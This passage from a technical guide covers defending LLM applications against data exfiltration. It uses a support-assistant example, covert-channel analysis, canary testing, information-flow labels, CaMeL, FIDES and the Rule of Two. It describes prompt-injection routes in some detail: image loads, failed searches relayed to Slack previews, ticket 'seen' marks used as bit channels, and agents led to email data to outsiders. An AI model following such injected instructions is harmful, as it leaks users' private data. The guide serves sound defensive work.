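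The developer should also note which sinks execute what they receive. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* distinguishes a command the model writes in prose, which no program runs, from the same command in a tool call.

### Kemmerer's shared resource matrix

*Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (Richard Kemmerer, 1983) describes a systematic way to find covert channels in operating systems. Earlier searches had mostly been informal, which gave little assurance that they had found every channel.

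Kemmerer's matrix has a row for each attribute of a shared resource, such as a file's contents or lock status, and a column for each operation, such as opening or locking a file. The analyst writes R in a cell if the operation references (reads) the attribute and M if the operation modifies it. Attributes need separate rows because one program may be able to read only a file's size, while another can read only its lock status.

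An attribute can carry information only if its row contains both an R and an M, so the analyst can discard the other rows. For each remaining row, a storage channel requires four things:

- The sender and the receiver both have access to the attribute.
- The sender can make it change.
- The receiver can detect the change.
- They have some way to start communicating and keep their actions in order.

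The analyst then reaches one of four conclusions about each use of the attribute: the two programs may already communicate legally, the receiver learns nothing useful, the sender and receiver are the same program, or there is a potential covert channel.

Kemmerer demonstrated the method on a small file system with eight operations and found two attributes that could serve as channels. One was the record of which programs had a file open. A program that may only read the file can signal 1 by opening it and 0 by leaving it closed. A program that may only write to the file then learns the bit by trying to lock the file, which fails if it is open.

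Some channels involve more than one attribute. Suppose a login operation reads the password file and updates a list of active users, and a second operation reads that list. The second operation never opens the password file, but the list may reveal something about it, so Kemmerer adds an R for the password file in the second operation's column. The analyst repeats this until no new entries can be added, which gives the transitive closure of the matrix.

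Kemmerer also applied the method to a secure network system, whose design he could not publish. The fastest channel could carry 5,000 bits per second, and a typical one could carry 20, enough to send a 128-bit key in under seven seconds. The designers then changed the system to block or slow the channels.

The UT Austin lecture slides *Detecting Covert Channels* state that the method doesn't work for timing channels. Kemmerer analysed one in his paper after adding the system clock as a row, but he had to work out for himself how two programs could exploit the channel.

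### A matrix for the support assistant

The columns in Kemmerer's matrix show which operations read and change each attribute. A developer of an LLM application mainly needs to know who can see the result, so the version below replaces the operations with people and companies. It omits M because model output can change every row. D means a party can see the change directly, and I means they can see it after another person or program passes it on. The matrix ignores any existing checks.

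| What output can change | Staff | Customers | Engineers | Ticket software company | Monitoring company | Owner of an outside web host |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed answer | D | | I | | | I |
| Search terms | | | I | D | I | I |
| "Seen" mark on a ticket | D | D | I | D | | |
| Email draft | D | I | I | | I | I |
| Log entry | | | D | | | I |
| Error report | | | D | | D | I |

The search terms show why the indirect entries matter. A failed search can leak private data to an outside server, which developers might overlook because the assistant has no tool for opening web pages. Suppose the model writes a web address containing private data into a search query and the search fails. The error reporter sends the query to the monitoring company, which posts it in Slack. Unless the monitoring company has turned previews off, Slack then fetches the address to make a preview, and the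 data reaches the owner of the host.

The "seen" mark is closer to Kemmerer's example. When the assistant opens a ticket, the ticket software shows the customer that support has seen it. An attacker who has submitted 20 tickets can check which ones the assistant opened. Each ticket is either seen or unseen, so together they can carry 20 bits, enough for a six-digit passcode. The developers could close this path by having the assistant read tickets without changing the mark.

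Kemmerer could ignore channels between two programs that were already allowed to communicate, but developers of LLM applications need to check an output path even when its reader is allowed to receive output. For example, a customer may receive email from a shop, but not an email that contains another customer's address.

### Triggers, observers and existing checks

The matrix shows who might see the data. The developer can then list each path separately, with the event that sends the data and the check that applies to it.

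| Path | Trigger | Observer | Existing check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer text | The model finishes an answer | Staff member | Classifier and pattern matcher |
| Images in the web chat | The browser renders the answer | Owner of the image host | Sanitizer and CSP |
| Images in the phone app | The app renders the answer | Owner of the image host | None |
| Search terms | The model searches for a ticket | Ticket software company | Limit of 200 characters |
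| "Seen" mark | The model opens a ticket | Customer who wrote it | None |
| Images in an email draft | A staff member opens the draft | Owner of the image host | None |
| Sent email | A staff member clicks "send" | Recipient | Staff member reads the draft |
| Log entry | Every model call | Engineers | Login, but no check on content |
| Images in the log dashboard | An engineer opens an entry | Owner of the image host | None |
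| Error report | A tool call fails | Monitoring company | Removes fields named "password" |
| Link in a Slack alert | The alert arrives | Owner of the linked host | None |

Five of the eleven paths have no check. The email draft appears twice because its two paths have different triggers. A careful staff member might notice a customer's bank details in the text and delete the draft, but opening the draft would already have loaded its images.

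The last column should say exactly what each check does. "Guardrail enabled" is too vague, because a guardrail may cover the answer and not the tool arguments. OpenAI's description of its link check is a good model, since it states one guarantee and lists several things the check doesn't guarantee. The entry for the log should say whether the log stores full tool arguments or only hashes or summaries of them, which OWASP's *Input threats* gives as an option.

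### Testing with canaries

An inventory records what the developers believe about their application, and some of it will be wrong. They can test it with canaries, which are harmless unique strings planted in test data. If a canary appears somewhere unexpected, it has revealed a path. A test of the support assistant could work as follows:

1. Set up a copy of the application in an isolated environment, with invented customers and no working access keys.
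2. Put a different canary in each private place, such as a customer's address, an old ticket and the system prompt, so that a canary found elsewhere identifies its source.
3. Send all web requests and name lookups to a test server that records and answers them. If the environment simply blocks lookups, the application may never make the web requests that would have followed.
4. Use every feature, and also cause failures, such as a search that times out or an answer that the filter blocks.
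5. Search for the canaries in the answer, web requests, name lookups, files, saved memory, logs, error reports and outgoing emails. Decode common formats and unpack compressed files first.

*Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) describes a similar recording setup. The researchers planted canary files in a sandbox, ran simulated ransomware that used an LLM, and recorded network traffic, disk activity and system calls on one timeline. They wanted to detect criminals' use of a model, but the shared timeline also helps a developer work out which event sent a canary. The model's answer isn't enough evidence by itself because, as in *Silent Egress*, a harmless answer can accompany a web request that contains a secret.

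It is best to run the test first with a small program in place of the real model. The program writes a canary into each response field and tool argument, which shows whether each path is open, regardless of whether a particular model would use it. This version of the test is also cheap and gives nearly the same result every time, so developers can run it before each release.

Tests with the real model then show how often it sends private data along an open path. The tests need repeating because the model's behaviour varies. OpenAI describes a 2025 attack on ChatGPT that worked in 50% of tests. Weights & Biases reports that when the US AI Safety Institute repeated its attacks on agents, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If a leak occurs in 5% of runs, a developer needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95).

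Some output paths depend on systems that an isolated environment can't include. Slack, for example, makes link previews on its own servers, so testing them requires a test workspace and a web domain that the developer controls, similar to the setup in PromptArmor's preview tests. According to MacRumors' *Link Previews in Popular Messaging Apps May Lead to Security Vulnerabilities* (2020), iMessage and WhatsApp make the preview on the sender's side, so the developer also has to record requests from the sending device. These tests should contain only invented data, because the canaries leave the application.

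A search for canaries finds only text that survives more or less intact. Xu, Cheng and colleagues sorted 8,119 pairs of inputs and outputs by how much of the input remained, from phrases copied exactly to outputs with no trace of the input. In between, the model might reword a phrase ("fix the login bug" became "Resolve the authentication issue"), summarize a long document, or reduce a whole product review to the number 4. A random canary in the review would have disappeared, even though a reader could still infer the customer's opinion from the number.

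Developers can detect some of these leaks by changing one private fact and comparing the results. For example, they could run the same task 30 times with a customer's refund approved and 30 times with it refused. If the assistant opens a particular ticket in 27 of the approved runs and 2 of the refused runs, the ticket's "seen" mark probably reveals the decision. A smaller difference might be due to chance.

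### Testing every client

The same answer can be safe in one client and leak data in another. OpenAI's first image check left the ChatGPT iOS app unprotected because the check relied on code in the web client, which called a checking service before displaying an image (Embrace The Red, *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*). Every other client needed its own code to do the same. Willison (2024) notes a similar leak in Claude's iOS app, which Anthropic had fixed by December 2024.

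The support assistant has the same problem because its sanitizer runs in the web page. Its developers should test the web chat, the iOS and Android apps, the email program that opens drafts, the log dashboard and Slack. They should also test older versions of the phone apps, since some users won't have updated. Embrace The Red suggests checking on the server, so that every client benefits. The support assistant's server could remove external images before it sends an answer to any client, but the developers would still need to test each client because its renderer may treat the same markup differently.

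### Why one average score misleads

Suppose that in a year the support assistant's model produces 10,500 pieces of private data that it shouldn't pass on. Of these, 10,000 are in answers and 500 are in the arguments of failed tool calls. The output filter catches 99% of those in answers, but nothing checks the error reports that contain the arguments.

| Option | Leaks in answers | Leaks in error reports | Total | Overall catch rate |
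|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current design | 100 | 500 | 600 | 94.3% |
| Improve the answer filter to 99.9% | 10 | 500 | 510 | 95.1% |
| Add a 90% effective check to error reports | 100 | 50 | 150 | 98.6% |

The first option makes the answer filter ten times better but prevents only 90 leaks, while the much weaker check on error reports prevents 450.

An average is even less useful against an attacker, because the attacker can choose the path. If 990 of 1,000 tests use the answer path and 10 use error reports, the application scores 98%. If the tests are split equally, it scores 49.5%. In both cases, an attacker who can make a search fail can send data to the monitoring company every time, and from there to Slack.

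Developers should therefore report the result and number of tests for each path, and separately label any paths they didn't test. Respan similarly recommends that testers report an untested OWASP risk category as untested instead of counting it as a pass. This matters in published research too, since AgentLeak's main experiment covered only three of its seven paths.

The developers also have to decide what counts as a failure. OpenAI aims to prevent ChatGPT from transmitting potentially sensitive information silently or without appropriate safeguards. An application would pass a test based on this aim if it blocked the canary, or if it showed the user the exact data and the destination and the user agreed. It would fail if its approval prompt showed only the name of the tool.

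### What testing can't show

A clean test result applies only to the conditions tested. A monthly report, an expired password or a question in another language may trigger code that the test never reached.

Developers also lack access to some evidence. In ShadowLeak, the request came from OpenAI's servers, so recording the user's network traffic would not have captured it. A developer can check whether data arrives at a test domain, but can't see everything that a model provider or monitoring company stores.

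The larger problem is that everyone may overlook a path. Kemmerer claimed that the matrix increases assurance that an analyst has found every channel but does not guarantee it. He also warned that a written description of a system can't reveal every channel. In his example, the description set no limit on how many programs could have a file open. The real code might have a limit, and the error produced when it is reached could then carry information. Developers therefore need to update the inventory from the finished code as well as the design.

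It helps if two people list the paths independently. If one finds nine, the other finds eight, and six appear on both lists, they have found eleven between them. A standard estimate of the total is 9 × 8 ÷ 6 = 12, which suggests they have missed one. The true number is probably higher, because the estimate assumes every path is equally easy to find, but both people are likely to overlook the same obscure ones.

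### Changes that require a new inventory

Kemmerer recommended updating the matrix whenever the system changes and checking the new entries for channels. Four kinds of change are especially important in an LLM application.

| Change | Effect on the support assistant | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| A renderer feature, such as diagrams | Diagrams may load outside images | Rendering in every client, the dashboard and email drafts |
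| A tool, such as one that opens courier pages | The assistant can contact outside hosts | The tool's requests, and its arguments in logs and error reports |
| A connector to the shop's accounting system | Every existing path can now carry bank details | Whether each existing check recognises the new data |
| A new permitted domain for images | The new host may forward data or accept uploads | Who owns the host and what its services do |

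The connector is the easiest to overlook because it may not add an output path. Embrace The Red notes that a long-standing leak in ChatGPT became more serious when ChatGPT gained access to earlier conversations, because an attacker could then steal those as well. A connector can also add a source of untrusted input if outsiders can write to it, for example by sending an invoice with hidden instructions.

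Developers can automate some of these reviews. The build system can stop a release if it finds a tool or permitted domain that isn't in the inventory. It can also run the canary tests after any update to the rendering library, since an update may turn on a feature the developers didn't request.

Other changes happen outside the code. A permitted domain can expire, as in ForcedLeak, or the monitoring company can start posting longer alerts in Slack. Neither change involves a release of the support assistant that would trigger a review, so the developers should also repeat the inventory on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months.

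## Designing filtering that covers every output path

Five of the support assistant's eleven output paths have no check. It would be better to follow the principle of complete mediation and let model output reach a sink only through code that checks it. If the developers instead wrote five more filters, each would need its own handling of encodings, odd characters and crashes, and the next feature might add a twelfth path that needs another filter.

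Security engineers use the term "reference monitor" for code that must run on every access, resist tampering and be small enough for someone to verify. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) give these standard requirements in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. In an LLM application, a reference monitor can be a gate, a short piece of ordinary software in front of each sink.

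### A gate in front of each sink

The gate for outgoing email could work as follows:

1. The application gives the gate the complete message, including attachments and any recipients that the application added itself.
2. The gate refuses any type of message or field that isn't on its list.
3. It parses the message, decodes encoded text, unpacks attachments and normalises the characters.
4. It checks the recipients and the content.
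5. It builds a new message from the checked parts and sends that.
6. If any step crashes or takes too long, it sends nothing and records the failure.

The gate has to be the only route to the mail server. If other parts of the application also have the server's password, a new feature can send email directly and skip every check. The developers should give the password only to the gate and have the firewall block all other connections to the server.

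Refusing by default applies to tools as well as destinations. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) describes a defence for agents that run on small models. The defence classifies each tool by the verbs in its name and description, such as "get" or "send", and refuses to run a tool whose verbs it doesn't recognise. A harmless tool with an unusual name then stops working, but the developer soon notices.

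A web address can contain text encoded twice. Decoding it once leaves any access key in that text still encoded, so the pattern matcher misses it. The gate can decode up to three times, for example, and reject anything that still contains encoded text.

The fifth step is to ensure that the gate sends what it checked. Suppose the gate scans summary.pdf, and the mail program then opens the file by name. An agent that can write files could replace it after the scan but before the mail program opens it. The gate should read the file once and send the copy it scanned. If it also scans a normalised copy, it should make that copy from the message it is about to send.

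Blocking output when a check fails to run makes the application less reliable. If a request passes through ten checks and each is available 99.9% of the time, about 1% of requests will fail because a check is unavailable (1 − 0.999¹⁰). But if the gate lets messages through when a check fails to run, an attacker may be able to disable the check, for example with a text so long that the classifier times out. Developers can make blocking less disruptive by choosing a suitable fallback for each sink. The chat can show a standard apology, an email can wait in a queue, and the log can record the time and path without the content.

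### Data labels as an algorithm

A gate can confirm that an email is going to a customer called Ana, but it can't tell from the text whether the delivery address in the email is hers. A data label can supply that information. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use labels with two parts: the set of people who may read the data, and whether the data comes from a trusted source. The application handles them as follows:

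1. When a tool reads data, the application attaches a label to it.
2. When the model writes something, the output gets the combined label of everything in the model's input.
3. When the application runs a tool, the result gets the combined label of the call, its arguments and any data the tool read.
4. Before a transfer, the gate compares the label with the sink.

To combine labels, the application keeps only the readers that all the inputs have in common. If *R*(*x*) is the set of people who may read *x*, then output based on *x*₁ to *x*ₙ has the readers

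*R*(output) = *R*(*x*₁) ∩ *R*(*x*₂) ∩ … ∩ *R*(*x*ₙ)

A sink may receive the output only if everyone who can read it there belongs to *R*(output). The output counts as trusted only if every input was trusted.

Suppose the support assistant drafts a reply to Ana about a late parcel. The returns policy is public, but only Ana and support staff may read her ticket. Another customer, Ben, has a ticket that only he and support staff may read.

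| | Permitted transfer | Refused transfer |
|---|---|---|
| What the model read | Returns policy, Ana's ticket | Returns policy, Ana's ticket, Ben's ticket |
| Readers of the draft | Support staff, Ana | Support staff |
| Recipient | Ana | Ana |
| Is Ana a permitted reader? | Yes | No |

The rule works even if the model rewords or encodes Ben's details. The label depends on what the model read, so the gate doesn't have to recognise anything in the text. This avoids the trouble pattern matchers had with reworded facts in AgentLeak.

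The same property makes labels too restrictive. The gate blocks the second email even if it doesn't mention Ben, because nobody can reliably trace which inputs influenced a sentence. Once the assistant has read two customers' tickets in one conversation, it can't write to either of them. The developers could start a new conversation for each customer, or have a staff member read and release individual messages.

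The reader rule doesn't stop a prompt injection from changing what the email says. Ana could write a ticket that makes the assistant promise her a large refund, and the rule would allow the email because she is permitted to read it. Costa and colleagues therefore add a second rule, which allows a tool call with serious consequences only if the call and its arguments are trusted. Ana's ticket is untrusted, so the assistant could not send a reply based on it without a person's approval.

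Both rules depend on correct initial labels. Narisetty and colleagues point out that in the deployed form of Costa's system, unlabeled data counts as trusted. A safer default would treat it as untrusted and readable only inside the company. They also warn that labels usually treat everything a user types as trusted, which is wrong if the user has pasted in a stranger's document.

### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) combines labels with a strict separation between planning and reading. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes its two-model design. A planning model decides what to do without ever reading untrusted data, and a quarantined model reads that data but has no tools.

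Suppose a staff member types "Email Ana the delivery date for the order in her latest ticket." CaMeL would handle the request roughly as follows:

1. The planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short Python program that fetches the ticket, extracts the order number, looks up the delivery date and emails it to Ana.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It stores the ticket in a variable, and the planning model never reads the contents.
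3. The program asks the quarantined model for the order number in the ticket.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. A value calculated from others inherits their restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments against a security policy that the developers have written.

If the ticket contains hidden instructions to forward every ticket to an outsider, they have no effect because the program has no step that forwards tickets. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this control-flow integrity, which means untrusted data can't add steps to the plan.

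Untrusted data can still change the values the plan uses. The hidden instructions could make the quarantined model return Ben's order number, and the program would then look up Ben's delivery date. The policy should catch this, since Ana isn't permitted to read Ben's record. Without a policy, the program would send the email.

Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings: office work, travel, banking and Slack. It hides malicious instructions in the data that the tasks use. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

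Part of the overhead comes from calling two models. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) estimates that the delay can exceed ten seconds if the quarantined model processes ten emails. It recommends storing plans for common requests. In internal tests, stored plans combined with ordinary parsers cut tokens and delay by up to half.

### FIDES

Costa and colleagues built FIDES at Microsoft. Its planning model works one step at a time, so it can react to some of what the tools return. When a result has a more restrictive label than the conversation so far, FIDES puts the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, and the conversation keeps its less restrictive label.

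Some tasks require the planning model to have some information about the hidden data. In one example from the paper, a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if it finds one. The planning model calls an isolated model, which has no tools, to check whether the emails contain a meeting request. The planning model restricts the answer to yes or no and reads it. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the details into a variable, which the planning model passes to the calendar tool.

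A yes or no is too short to contain a malicious instruction, but a series of them could still leak a secret, so a developer who allows such answers should also limit their number. Costa and colleagues did not test restricted answers.

The FIDES evaluation used AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the underlying model. The attack counts below omit cases that the researchers considered misjudged after checking by hand.

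| Planner | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no label checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Hides untrusted data and never reads it, no label checks | 0 | 47.5% | 43.0% | 57.4% | 38.1% |
| FIDES, no label checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
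| FIDES, with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

With GPT-4o and label checks on, FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four settings, compared with 42% for the ordinary planner. Costa and colleagues call the loss of usefulness modest, which is hard to accept for GPT-4o, since the ordinary planner averaged 84% without checks. Their case is stronger for OpenAI's o1, a more capable reasoning model. With o1, FIDES's lead over the ordinary planner doubled to 16 points when checks were on, and FIDES came within 6.3 points of the ordinary planner when checks were off.

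The planner that never reads untrusted data completed 47% of tasks on average, almost as many as FIDES with checks. Some of those successes came from lucky guesses or tasks where doing nothing was correct. Even so, hiding all untrusted data from the planner may be a reasonable way to start for a developer who can't yet maintain labels.

The result of zero successful attacks depends on near-perfect labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. Developers of real applications don't have a list of future attacks, so they would have to mark every field that an outsider can influence as untrusted, which would probably block more tasks.

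### Independent tests of the two designs

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports a rerun of CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With its policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but it completed only 18 of the 48 runs that contained no attack (37.5%). Turning the checks off roughly doubled the completion rate. The banking tasks are unusually hard for such systems because several ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the defence is designed to prevent. This may explain much of the gap between 37.5% and the 77% reported in the CaMeL paper.

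Garby and colleagues also found gaps in how CaMeL tracks labels. In a simplified example, a program sets a public variable to "rich" and changes it only if a customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, the change never runs, so CaMeL doesn't mark the variable as secret, even though its value reveals that the balance is high. A second gap is outside the interpreter, in the loop that retries a failed program. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, so an attacker who can cause repeated attempts could obtain the whole secret.

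FIDES deliberately doesn't track information revealed by the choice of which tools to call, so labels of this kind would not stop information from leaking through the support assistant's "seen" mark.

The researchers' own agent, Randori, handles over-restrictive labels with an explicit step in the plan, called endorsement, that marks a particular untrusted value as trusted. A reviewer can find every endorsement in the plan. Randori completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with its checks on, and resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked Randori to pay a bill by following the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file.

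Xu, Liu and Nakayama tested CaMeL on 15 open-weight models, most of them small. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, 17 of them against a single model. But small models often can't write the working program that CaMeL needs, and one model failed to do so in 68% of cases. When there was no attack, agents using CaMeL completed 24.9% of tasks on average, compared with 59.4% for undefended agents.

Three other defences tested had the agent's model write rules for what the agent may do, such as a list of permitted calls. They let through between 214 and 676 attacks because the rules permitted them, even though the enforcement worked. A model shouldn't write the rules that restrict it, for the same reason that a coding agent shouldn't be able to edit its own approval settings.

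Under CapLite's simpler rule, a recipient, amount or web address must appear in the user's request, or the user must confirm it. No attack succeeded in the same 13,935 trials, and CapLite used less than a fifth of CaMeL's tokens. However, it completed only 28.1% of tasks, mainly because the small models planned badly. The rule also doesn't restrict the text of a message, so private data could still reach a recipient the user named.

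Protection for one agent doesn't automatically extend to several. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each with its own copy of CaMeL, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent put the summary, with the instruction inside it, into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as trusted and added the email to its plan.

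The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data separately and keeping the labels attached. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with the fix. The difference between the last two results is small, so the Slack example is better evidence that the fix matters. The researchers ran all these tests without CaMeL's data policies, which might have blocked the email to the outsider.

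*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model can't look at the screen, so it has to plan ahead for cookie notices, login pages and failed clicks. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with 5 for AgentDojo, and the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice, which the agent already had instructions to click. Labels help little here because the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen.

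### Removing a capability

A developer can avoid much of this filtering by removing something an attack needs. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrusted input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it changes state or communicates externally. An agent that needs all three must be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions.

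The rule resembles Willison's three conditions for data theft, but the rule's third property also covers actions that stay inside the company, such as deleting a record. The support assistant has all three properties, and each way of removing one has a different drawback.

| What the assistant keeps | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Private data and outward actions | Reading tickets, since any customer can write one |
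| Untrusted text and outward actions | Access to customer records |
| Untrusted text and private data | Sending emails without a person's approval |

Only the last option leaves a useful support assistant. Meta also allows an agent to change its properties partway through a session. For example, it could read the web, then permanently lose its outside connections before opening internal systems. The developers have to count saved memory as well, since it carries data between sessions.

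Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting that removes outward connections. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes it as a setting for people with unusually high security needs, such as executives. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June.

In this mode, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. That should also stop ZombieAgent's method. Users lose current search results, most images in answers, Deep Research, agent mode and file downloads for analysis.

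OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page, lists several things the setting doesn't change, including memory, file uploads, shared conversations and the network access of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Company administrators also decide which connected apps stay on. OpenAI advises them not to let an app write anything unless they can confirm that an attacker can't see the result, which is information that the observer column in an inventory records. OpenAI says the setting substantially reduces the risk of data theft but doesn't guarantee that none will occur.

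A developer can also have a separate model without tools read untrusted text, as CaMeL and FIDES do, without adopting their labels. An injected instruction can't make that model send an email, but it can still make it write a false summary or include an image address in the summary, so the application must still sanitize the output as usual before displaying it. The planning model can't adapt to text it hasn't read unless the developer passes it some of that text and accepts the risk of injection.

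Such a separation can fail if the plan lets the untrusted text determine which tools run. In Garby and colleagues' tests without policy checks, a user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that could run any tool the file requested, and two attacks succeeded.

### What a person needs to see before approving

All these designs rely on user approval for some of the transfers they can't otherwise permit. Approval protects data only if the person can tell a harmful transfer from a harmless one. "Allow send_email?" gives them nothing to judge. A useful prompt shows:

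- the recipient, and whether they are outside the company
- the complete decoded message and the text of any attachments
- whose data the message may contain and where it came from
- the reason the application stopped, such as "This conversation includes Ben's ticket, which Ana may not read."

Labels can supply the last two items. If the message contains an encoded block that the application can't decode, the person can't judge it either, so the application should refuse the transfer instead of asking for approval. The approval should apply only to the exact message shown, and the application should ask again if anything changes.

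Costa and colleagues, Meta, and Narisetty and colleagues all warn that people may approve requests out of habit, but none reports how often this happens. The concern is reasonable, because if a staff member is asked to approve 40 emails a day and one a year is malicious, they see about 10,000 harmless requests for each harmful one.

Developers can limit the risk by asking for confirmation less often. In CapLite's tests, 8–12% of failed tasks failed because the system needed a confirmation that the test never gave. That is about 6–9% of all tasks, though the figure might be higher with a model that made fewer planning mistakes. Users are more likely to pay attention to a prompt that appears in one task out of fifteen than to one that appears in every task.

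Testing the application with a simulated user who approves everything is also useful. Narisetty and colleagues report doing this when they attacked Progent, their own system for checking tool calls against a list of privileges. Attacks succeeded in roughly 0.5–4.2% of cases, so the other rules still gave substantial protection without relying on user approval.

### The dispute over classifiers

Garby and colleagues describe using classifiers against prompt injection as an arms race that guarantees nothing. Narisetty and colleagues argue that the history of SQL injection supports this view, since parameterized queries, rather than better recognition of malicious queries, solved that problem.

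Their strongest evidence is a study by Nasr and colleagues, who attacked twelve published defences after studying how each one worked. Original evaluations of most of these defences had found almost no successful attacks, but the researchers got past most of the twelve more than 90% of the time. One of the twelve was Prompt Guard, a classifier that Meta recommends alongside the Rule of Two.

Attackers are also more likely to overcome a model's own resistance if they can try repeatedly. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5, in which attacks on coding tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one in a hundred would succeed 99% of the time. The actual rate was lower, so some targets were evidently much harder to attack than others, but 63% is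 still far too high for an application with no other protection.

Tests of fixed rules have been less demanding. Narisetty and colleagues wrote an attack specifically to bypass Progent, and it succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for a standard attack. They used one small model and one kind of attack, and they suggest that disguising the instructions may have made the agent less likely to follow them. Their company is also building a product on this approach, so a stronger independent test would be useful.

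Even people who distrust classifiers have reasons to keep them, because labels don't show whether an answer contains instructions for making a weapon, and a false summary may break no rule about who can read what. Randori's two failures are another reason. Garby and colleagues say the agent could have refused the malicious payment only by recognising the file's text as suspicious or by refusing all payments based on files.

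The support assistant should therefore have a classifier for disallowed content in answers, and could use another to alert engineers to likely injections. Neither should be able to loosen a fixed rule. Costa and colleagues suggest that a system might mark a document as trusted after a classifier has passed it, though they warn against relying too heavily on such detectors. If a system did this, an attack that got past the classifier would also get past the label check. If classifiers can only add restrictions, the other rules still apply when a classifier misses an attack.

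### A rule for each path of the support assistant

The developers can now assign a rule to each of the eleven paths.

| Path | Rule | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Answer text | Search with the staff member's own permissions, and block disallowed content with a classifier | Some harmless answers |
| Images in the web chat | Remove outside images on the server and block them with a CSP | Outside pictures |
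| Images in the phone app | Remove outside images on the server | Outside pictures |
| Search terms | Accept only an order number, a customer number or words from a fixed list | Free-text search |
| "Seen" mark | Read tickets without changing the mark | An automatic sign to customers that someone has looked |
| Images in an email draft | Show drafts as plain text | Formatting |
| Sent email | Take the recipient from the ticket, check the label, and have a staff member approve the exact message | Replies based on several customers' tickets |
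| Log entry | Keep the text in a separate log that few people can open | Some speed in fixing faults |
| Images in the log dashboard | Show entries as plain text | A preview of the formatted answer |
| Error report | Send only the tool's name and an error code | Details that help the monitoring company |
| Link in a Slack alert | Use fixed wording with a record number, and turn previews off | The full error message in Slack |

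Nine of the rules need neither a classifier nor data labels, so the developers can introduce them first. Most of these rules remove the model's text or stop software from acting on it, so they will keep working if the company changes models. The fixed list of search words needs some maintenance, and staff will want a quick way to propose additions.

Labels take more upkeep, but the assistant needs them only for tickets and customer records. The shop's database already links each of these to a customer, so the application can generate the reader sets automatically. If the company later connects its accounting system, the gate should block any email based on accounting data until someone has decided who may read that data.

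Since staff already read every email before it goes out, the developers could run the label check for two weeks without blocking anything and record what it would have refused. If most of those refusals would have occurred because a search returned other customers' tickets, the developers can limit each conversation to one customer before they turn blocking on.
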